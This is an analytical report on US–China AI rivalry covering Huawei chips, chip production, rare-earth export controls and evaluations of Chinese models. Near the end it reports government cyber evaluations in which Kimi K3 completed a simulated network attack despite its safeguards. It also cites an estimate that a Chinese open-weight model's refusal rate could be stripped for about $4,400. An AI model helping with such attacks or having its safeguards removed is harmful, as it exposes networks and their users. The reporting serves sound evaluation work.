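| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960 | Early 2027 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 8 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 2025 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | About 35 | 22 |

A B300 is therefore nearly seven times as fast as an Ascend 950, and a Rubin chip is more than seventeen times as fast. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, doesn't handle 4-bit numbers, but it is twice as fast as the 950 with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei will stay three to four years behind on individual chips until at least 2030.

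The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which matters more for writing answers. At the prices Epoch AI assumed, $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60% because parts are short. The 950DT therefore probably offers less bandwidth per dollar than the B300 now, unless Epoch AI's assumed price already included the increase.

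SMIC's next process will add only about 20% to transistor density, so most of Huawei's planned gains have to come from putting more silicon into each package. Such packages are harder to assemble, and each faulty one wastes more good parts.

### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, spread over 16 racks, with links fast enough for them to work on one problem. The closest Nvidia product is the NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The comparison below uses 16-bit numbers because the 910C doesn't support the shorter formats. The power figures are approximate.

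| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Petaflops per chip | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Total petaflops | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Power | 560 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per petaflop | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW | 2.3 |

Huawei's system is faster overall, but it takes more than five times as many chips and uses more than twice as much electricity for the same work. The electricity is the smaller problem because China has been adding power stations much faster than the United States. The extra chips are harder to supply when HBM is scarce.

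Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from its 910C chip (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). Its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. At 2 petaflops per chip, a full system would match the computing power of about 17 Nvidia B300 racks, but it needs 128 racks.

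The SuperPoD's on-paper figures overstate its performance. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do that with thousands of chips, so data travelling between distant racks has to share links and may be delayed. The system will do well if programmers can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. One promising use is running models made of many specialised parts, only a few of which work on each word, because the parts can sit on different chips and exchange very short messages. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that outsiders would need to judge the system's performance. It has outlined a next-generation system of up to 15,488 Ascend 960s, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*.

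### How many chips China makes

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 chips that year. SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000, according to The Decoder, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. Part of the difference may come from dies made by TSMC. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million of them, enough for every Ascend chip shipped in 2024 and 2025 if each used two. Shipments in those years are therefore poor evidence of how much SMIC can produce.

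For 2026, Bloomberg's sources gave a target of up to 1.6 million dies, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That would make about 800,000 chips, just over half of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI breaks its 1.5 million down by the memory each chip uses:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with slower memory that Chinese factories can supply
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM
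- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM

Chinese HBM therefore goes into only 16% of the chips, and even that estimate may be too high. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. If CXMT still makes HBM only in small trial runs, as Tom's Hardware reports, it is well behind that schedule. Epoch AI also assumes some HBM will come from XMC, a smaller company, though nobody has confirmed that its production line is running.

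Chip counts exaggerate Huawei's position because its chips are weaker. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output in 2025 and compared the company's total processing power with Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute cites a separate estimate by the Institute for Progress that compares Huawei with all American production.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
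|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | 5% | 4% | 2% | – |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | – | Under 4% | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | – | About 0.5% | – | About 1% |
| Institute for Progress | – | 1–2% | – | – |

The groups disagree about how many chips Huawei makes, but none puts its share of processing power above about 6%, even at the top of Epoch AI's range.

SMIC's wafer supply probably isn't limiting Huawei at present. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. A wafer holds about 140 dies of the size used in the Ascend 950. At the 35% yield from the earlier example, that makes about 25 chips, so the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need only about 3,600 wafers a month. The true number could be several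 times higher and still be within SMIC's capacity. But Huawei also needs SMIC for its phone chips, and other companies compete for the remaining capacity. One of them, the Chinese designer Cambricon, wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports.

### Training and running models on Ascend

Running a finished model on Chinese chips is much easier than training a new one. DeepSeek has published the weights of its V4-Pro model, and the open-source project vLLM Ascend lists support for running it on several Huawei systems, according to Global Times. This support doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train the model. Inc. Russia reports that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run finished models.

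DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, Epoch AI says. Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, are much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. In a long training run, a fault in the software or the network can also stop every chip at once.

Some developers report training models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's researchers said in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter language model, on 8,192 of them. The speech-technology company iFlytek says it trains its Spark models on Huawei hardware, and Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had done the same with its image generator, GLM-Image. These are the companies' own accounts, and none of the three models is among China's leading general-purpose models. The accounts show that Ascend can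 handle large training runs, but the best Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia when they have a choice.

That may change as Huawei's systems improve. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia. They would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but would have the processing power of only about 80,000 H100s.

### Total computing power

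The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, 80,000 Hours reports. The Institute for Progress puts China's total in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, while ChinaTalk's November figures imply about 6 million.

Multiplying these numbers to get an American total would be risky. Sixteen times 4.6 million is about 74 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in all of 2026. The ratio and the Chinese total probably come from different ways of counting. An American advantage of more than ten to one is plausible, but the exact figure isn't well established.

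The gap in production is even wider. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. China has more computing power than its own factories could have produced because much of it comes from American-designed chips. The Institute for Progress expects these chips to provide about 65% of China's computing power in 2027, according to ServerNews.

### Do American controls help Huawei?

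Jensen Huang thinks American controls could help China build a rival to Nvidia. In remarks prepared for a closed-door congressional interview on December 1, he warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G". In IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*, he argues that shutting out American suppliers gives Huawei a protected home market, where it can improve its products and set technical standards before expanding abroad. Huawei became the largest supplier of 5G network equipment, and Washington then spent years persuading allies to remove it.

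The comparison with 5G has two weaknesses. Huawei built its 5G business before Washington stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020. Huawei also had enough 5G equipment to export. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, says the company has no plans for large exports of AI chips because it can't meet demand at home. For now, countries that want to build large data centres can't get the chips from Huawei as they got 5G equipment.

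David Shin of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses expects U.S. chip controls to hurt China in the short term but speed up its drive for self-sufficiency. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*, which quotes him, says Huawei spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thanked President Trump in an interview and said it was only a "matter of time" before China overtook the United States.

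Chris Miller, a historian at Tufts University and author of *Chip War*, disagrees. He argues that China can't make enough advanced chips, whatever the demand, because it can't buy the best chipmaking machines. He expects Huawei's output in 2027 to be only 4% of Nvidia's. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, is more optimistic about China's industry but also told Global Times that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck. Miller emphasizes lithography more than the estimates for 2026 support, since memory currently limits the number of chips. But the memory shortage also comes partly from American controls, so his conclusion still holds.

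Much of the disagreement comes from treating the export controls as a single policy. Restrictions on finished chips bring Huawei customers, while restrictions on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) make it harder for Huawei to supply them. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra customers won't increase its output much this year. They give Huawei money to invest, but Beijing could also protect Huawei from competition by keeping American chips out, as it did with the H200.

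Huang's argument is strongest on software. Developers who have to use Ascend will help Huawei fix CANN, and they don't need more HBM to do so. Epoch AI thinks this has begun but that CANN is still years behind. Analysts quoted by Lin expect that by 2027 Ascend systems will fill part of the gap left by the November rule.

The record so far gives some support to Huang's argument about China's effort and more to Miller's about its output. Huawei has brought its next chip forward, as Huang's argument would predict. The Institute for Progress had expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest, but the Ascend 960 could now do so on paper by March. However, much of the growth in Huawei's shipments depended on foreign dies and memory, and its share of processing power has stayed tiny. The figures can't show how fast China would have moved without the controls. It was already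 trying to replace foreign chips before 2022, and with free access to ASML's machines it might have made more of its own.

The controls have also pushed Huawei towards methods they barely cover. It plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Huawei says this raised the transistor density of its 2026 phone chip by 54%. AI chips are larger and hotter, so the first stacked Ascend isn't due until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to sell chips with denser stacked layers. China can still import most of the machines it needs to bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

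More Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help sooner. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese factories make 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s a year, at most about 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

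## China's controls on rare earths and other minerals

Foreign manufacturers depend on China for minerals, above all the rare earths in strong magnets. In 2023 the Chinese government began requiring licenses to export two metals. By 2025 it was claiming authority over goods that foreign factories make with small amounts of Chinese material. It suspended its broadest controls in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with the United States. The truce now runs until January 10, 2027.

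### Why refining and magnets matter more than mines

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements with similar chemical properties. Many are fairly common in the earth's crust, but they occur mixed together, and separating them is slow and polluting. Manufacturers use several of them in permanent magnets, which allow electric motors to be small and powerful. Cars, weapons, data-centre equipment and robot joints contain these magnets.

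A mining company crushes the ore and concentrates the valuable minerals. A refinery then separates the concentrate into oxides of the individual rare earth elements, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) regards as the hardest technical step. Other plants turn the oxides into metals, then alloy powders, and finally magnets. China's share of world output rises from mining to magnets.

| Stage | China's share |
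|---|---|
| Known deposits | 40% |
| Mining | 60% |
| Refining | 91% |
| Permanent magnets | 94% |

The share of deposits covers all rare earths and comes from American government data in Gulf News' *China bolsters export controls on rare-earth industry*. The other figures are from the IEA, and the mining and refining figures cover only the elements used in magnets. In 2005 China made about half of the world's magnets of the main type.

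A new mine outside China does little to reduce dependence on China if its owner still sends the ore there for refining. Many mining companies do so because Chinese refining is cheaper, Gulf News reports. Beijing invested heavily in refineries for decades, often without the environmental oversight that Western countries require, and Chinese patents make it harder for foreign companies to enter the business. Experience is also scarce outside China. MP Materials, a leading American producer, had help from the Chinese company Shenghe Resources when it developed its Mountain Pass mine in 2017, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*. China banned exports of rare-earth processing technology in 2023, and in October 2025 it restricted exports of further know-how, including how to repair and upgrade production lines.

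China also produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, but only 36% of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. Refiners get most gallium as a by-product of aluminium production, so other countries can't simply open gallium mines. A gallium shortage would hurt makers of power electronics and radio chips, but it wouldn't directly stop production of Nvidia's processors, which are silicon chips. Germanium is used in infrared optics and optical fibre.

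### From licences to control of foreign-made goods

Beijing began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, ten months after the first sweeping American chip controls. It later added antimony. In December 2024, the same month BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of all three, and of superhard materials, to the United States. It also tightened reviews of graphite exports to American buyers. The ban caused shortages in the United States, and some companies brought in the metals through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). Chinese buyers use similar routes to obtain American chips.

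On April 4, 2025, days after President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covered their compounds and magnets that contain them. Magnet makers add a little dysprosium or terbium so that magnets stay strong when a motor gets hot. China could therefore hold up shipments of high-performance magnets without restricting neodymium, the main rare earth in them.

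In October 2025 the Chinese government claimed authority over some exports by foreign companies. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and magnet parts if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A German manufacturer that put $1 worth of Chinese dysprosium into a $1,000 magnet assembly would have needed a licence to sell it to a customer in France. The notice also covered sputtering targets, which are blocks of material that chipmakers use to deposit thin films on wafers.

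In *China tightens export controls on rare earths*, the law firm CMS identifies two legal devices in the notice, both of which the United States had used for years. A de minimis rule controls a foreign product that contains more than a set share of restricted material. The American threshold is normally 10% or 25%, so China's 0.1% was far stricter. A foreign direct product rule controls goods that a foreign factory makes with restricted technology. BIS used this rule to control memory made in South Korea.

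The ministry also planned to refuse most licences for foreign military users and for companies on its control lists, including subsidiaries at least 50% owned by a listed company. BIS had adopted its own 50% rule, the Affiliates Rule, weeks earlier. Chinese officials would decide case by case on exports for advanced logic and memory chips, the equipment and materials for making them, and AI research with potential military uses. That could have given Beijing leverage over suppliers to TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML, the companies that Washington's own chip controls rely on.

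A ministry spokesperson said foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users. But Chinese officials would have struggled to trace a few grams of dysprosium through several foreign factories. They wanted each seller to give the next buyer a written declaration of the Chinese content. China suspended the notice on November 7, 2025, more than three weeks before the provisions on foreign-made goods were due to take effect, so this approach was never tested.

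### What the truce suspended

Trump and Xi agreed to the truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. The table lists the measures most important for technology and minerals, and the main tariff concession.

| Government | What it suspended | First expiry date | Current expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | October 2025 rare-earth rules | November 2026 | January 10, 2027 |
| China | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US | November 27, 2026 | January 27, 2027 |
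| United States | Affiliates Rule | November 9, 2026 | January 10, 2027 |
| United States | Higher "reciprocal" tariffs on Chinese goods | November 10, 2026 | January 10, 2027 |

The United States also cut its other tariffs on China by 10 percentage points and suspended measures against Chinese shipping. China promised to buy American soybeans and dropped retaliatory tariffs. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) doesn't list the American thresholds for AI chips among the concessions.

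China still restricts mineral exports more than the White House said it would. The White House said that China would issue general licences for American buyers and their suppliers, which would amount to the "de facto removal" of all the mineral controls it had imposed since 2023. But companies still need licences under the rules of April 2025, which the suspension never covered, and China still prohibits sales to American military users. In September 2026 American officials were complaining of delayed shipments, and in November US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer was still pressing Beijing to increase supplies.

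On September 23, as Xi arrived in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the trade truce would be extended to January 10, 2027. Greer said the US had first considered an extension of three to six months, while Beijing wanted a longer period of stability, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's coverage.

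The suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony had a separate deadline. On November 24, three days before it expired, the ministry extended the suspension until January 27. The extension also covers superhard materials and the stricter graphite reviews. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, told Voice of America that Beijing had extended a pause on restrictions aimed at the United States but kept its system of export controls (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

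Beijing continued to add restrictions during the truce. In June 2026 Washington expanded its list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, and two weeks later China put export controls on ten American organisations. They included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two of the companies trying to build an American supply chain. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* calls the move largely symbolic for Chinese magnet exports but forecasts higher costs and delays for American rare-earth projects.

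### Effects on supply

The April 2025 controls sharply reduced Chinese exports in April and May, and some carmakers cut production or temporarily closed factories, the IEA found. The agency has since estimated that fully applying the October rules could put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk, according to Khaleej Times' *Investment in critical minerals falls in 2025*. That figure measures how much output depends on the materials, and actual losses would probably be much smaller because companies have stocks and can change some designs.

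Licensing alone can sharply restrict supply, as it has for yttrium, which manufacturers use in coatings that protect turbine blades from heat. China's exports of yttrium oxide are running at about two-fifths of their 2023–2024 average, according to UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions*. Japan received 4,000 kilograms in September 2026, down from 51,000 kilograms a year earlier. A tonne of yttrium costs about $1.15 million in Europe, roughly 125 times the $9,144 it costs in China. Before the controls, the two prices were almost equal.

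These figures provide little information about American buyers, whom the general licences were supposed to help. Japan may also be an extreme case, because its relations with Beijing have been poor since late 2025. But the European price suggests that the shortage extends well beyond Japan.

### How long replacement would take

Other countries are adding capacity slowly. The Australian company Lynas plans to start producing yttrium in Malaysia in 2028, while USA Rare Earth has so far sent a customer samples from a demonstration plant in Colorado. According to the IEA, new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia have already reduced China's share of rare-earth refining a little. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, reports that this capacity is still relatively small and that global investment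 in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025.

Governments more than quadrupled their financing commitments between 2023 and 2025, but refineries outside China have trouble finding specialised equipment and experienced staff as well as money. They also need sulphuric acid, which events in the Middle East and a Chinese export control have made scarce. GTR's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms* reports that the IEA estimates demand for rare earths will grow by 50% by 2035.

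A refinery that is very profitable at today's European yttrium price could go bankrupt if China resumed normal exports and the price fell back. Private companies may therefore want a government to guarantee a minimum price before they build one.

Foreign buyers may find substitutes for one element within a few years, but replacing the whole chain from ore to magnet will probably take much longer. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, said Beijing could accept a two-month extension of the truce because the United States couldn't end its dependence in that time.

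### Mineral leverage and American chip policy

Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, a substantial concession to Beijing, in return for a delay to China's October controls. This exchange, which the law firm Wiley also describes in *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, is the best evidence that minerals have restrained American technology controls.

It is harder to show that China's mineral controls changed American policy on AI chips themselves. The Trump administration allowed H20 sales three months after China introduced rare-earth licensing, and it announced H200 sales less than six weeks after the Busan meeting. The timing fits the theory that the administration was trading chips for minerals. But Nvidia had lobbied for the sales, and officials such as David Sacks thought the sales would serve American interests regardless of minerals.

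The November 2026 rule on rented chips shows the limits of China's leverage. Washington issued it during the truce, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Treasury, whose secretary negotiates the truce, helped write the rule, so the administration almost certainly knew the risk to mineral supplies. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry extended the suspension of its mineral ban, although it could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire.

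Beijing had reasons not to reimpose rare-earth controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Chinese officials saw divisions within the American government and wanted to preserve their relationship with Trump. Reimposing the controls would have wrecked the truce. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that Washington was also preparing a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it could double the rate if trade talks collapsed. A new cut-off would also have given foreign governments another reason to pay for refineries outside China.

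The published American commitments didn't mention rented chips, so Washington could issue the rule without breaking them. But Beijing may have understood the leaders' private talks to rule out any major new restriction. Washington might also have imposed harsher controls if it had not needed Chinese minerals. The administration left the Affiliates Rule suspended and promised to consider licences for rented chips case by case, though there is no public evidence that minerals explain the promise on licences.

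China's leverage was enough to get one American rule suspended, but it hasn't given Beijing the power to block new chip controls. Both governments must decide in January whether to renew their suspensions. The new Congress takes office the same month, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, expects Democrats to press for stricter controls on advanced AI chips.

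## How close Chinese AI models are, and why their weights are open

The best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by months rather than years, even though China is short of chips and the United States probably has more than ten times as much AI computing power. Many people first noticed how close Chinese models were in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model. Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their leading models, so an American business can run one on its own servers without paying the developer.

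### DeepSeek R1 and the $6 million

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier but kept the training method secret. DeepSeek published its method and the weights. It started with V3, the general model it had released in December 2024, and reinforced the model's successful attempts at math and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Developers often train a second large model to judge the attempts, but DeepSeek saved that expense by having the model try each problem several times and comparing each attempt's score with the group's average. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched o1.

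The price attracted even more attention. DeepSeek had reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800 chips, which it valued at a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

This figure covers a single training run. It leaves out salaries, data, the extra training that turned V3 into R1 (which DeepSeek later put at about $294,000) and, as DeepSeek pointed out, earlier research and trial runs. American companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to train their models, according to 80,000 Hours, so DeepSeek's run was cheap, but building R1 from nothing would have cost more than $6 million.

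Investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, the largest one-day loss for any company in American stock market history. Investors overlooked the possibility that developers would use the savings to train bigger models and serve more customers, and Nvidia's sales kept growing.

R1's release was awkward for officials in Washington, because a little-known Chinese company had come close to OpenAI after more than two years of US restrictions on advanced chips. Jensen Huang was among those who said the controls had failed. R1 is weak evidence for that, because DeepSeek had used H800s, which the original rule didn't cover. R1's efficiency was real, though, and Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes it mainly to a change in reinforcement learning rather than to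 copying from American competitors.

### How test scores become months

The US Commerce Department tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. To evaluate DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method that psychologists use to grade exams. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit the results, using this formula:

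probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI puts ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

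CAISI converts the score into a lag by finding when the best American models were about as good. V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI puts the lag at eight months. The same lag can mean a larger difference in ability when American models are improving faster.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests, called benchmarks, into one index. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared the cyber skills of open-weight models with those of the most capable closed ones. In July 2026 CAISI also evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). For this evaluation, the table counts each lag from the release of the American model that GLM-5.2 matched.

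| Evaluator | Date | Models and tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | Best Chinese models since 2023, many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four fields | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Leading open-weight models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
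| 80,000 Hours | November 2026 | Best Chinese models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones can differ by half a year depending on the tests used. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found little difference in competition mathematics, where V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on every test and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, but these tests are now too easy to distinguish the best models. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap was about as wide on a test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

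CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks private. Private tests are usually better evidence because developers can train a model on the questions in a public test, sometimes by accident when the answers are on the web. But outsiders can't check the tasks, and CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. It points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two months later it published a shorter lag for GLM-5.2.

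That shorter lag doesn't prove that China was catching up. The July results leave out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest fields, so part of the drop from eight months to six may come from the change in tests.

Estimates also depend on which American models count. Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, but kept it from general release. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57%, the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. CAISI ran the American models without some of the public versions' safeguards, so a customer would have seen a smaller gap.

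The gap also varies with release dates. It is usually smallest on the day a strong Chinese model appears and grows with each new American release, so an evaluator who publishes only after major Chinese launches will tend to report short lags.

CAISI also compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model with a similar ability score. V4 Pro is cheaper per word of output but more expensive for new input, and the cost of a task also depends on how much text the model writes to reach the answer. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. In 2025, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on both cost and performance. Chinese models are now good value, but a buyer who doesn't need the weights can sometimes get similar ability from a small American model for about the same money.

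Taken together, the estimates put the overall gap at six to eight months in the spring and summer of 2026. It was probably shorter for cyber skills.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Within hours it became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding ranking, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released newer models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap between the two countries "narrow and fragile".

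Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. When the British and American institutes tested it together, it scored 32.2% for exploit development, above GLM-5.2 but well below the American average of 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In another part of the assessment, described in TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the testers had already given the model access to it. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

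Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought Kimi K3 typically matched or trailed the two leading American models. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) also noticed some brittleness, meaning the model could fail in ways its test scores would not suggest. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, but Clark's view fits the uneven results.

Washington reacted more sharply than the tests alone would explain. Within a week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft", and the White House had accused Moonshot of copying one of Anthropic's models through distillation. David Sacks concluded that the United States must not slow its developers down with excessive regulation. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI, called Kimi K3 a genuinely capable model.

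A month later Zhipu introduced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In September an American developer judged that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

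The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China conclude in a joint report that people can no longer assume China is six months behind in cyber skills. A gap of five months is little different from six, and it is within UK AISI's range. The greater change was in who could obtain the capability, because Zhipu let anyone download its model, while Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview. The committees also cite an estimate that someone could cut the Chinese model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for $4,400.

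### Will the gap widen in 2027?

Some forecasters expect the American lead to grow. According to Global Times, CNBC reported in late November that tighter access to Nvidia chips and new limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027. ChinaTalk has suggested that the November rule on rented chips alone could add six months to the gap. Even Xiang Ligang, the Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that the gap could last "for quite some time" because large training clusters are expensive. He expects China to do better at making useful models affordable.

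Only months earlier, others were predicting that the gap would shrink. Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought that Kimi K3 could reduce it to weeks. One technology executive told NDTV that the open-source gap had fallen from ten months to four and would soon disappear. He was extrapolating from UK AISI's figures, which had put open-weight models six to ten months behind in 2025. But UK AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in American models' cyber skills.

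The gap between Chinese and American models seems more likely to widen than to close if Washington enforces the new rule. Chinese developers have relied on rented chips and on the outputs of American models, and both are becoming harder to get. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DeepSeek plans to train its next-generation model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with the project due in 2027. If V5 arrives on time and is no more than six or eight months behind the best American models, restrictions on Nvidia chips will look less effective.

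### Why Chinese companies release their weights

The leading American developers keep their best models behind paid services. A Chinese company that did the same would struggle to win foreign customers, many of whom don't want to send their data to China. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own computers and adapt it to their work. This is one reason Alibaba offers its Qwen models in many sizes. A new developer also becomes known much faster when thousands of programmers can try its model for free.

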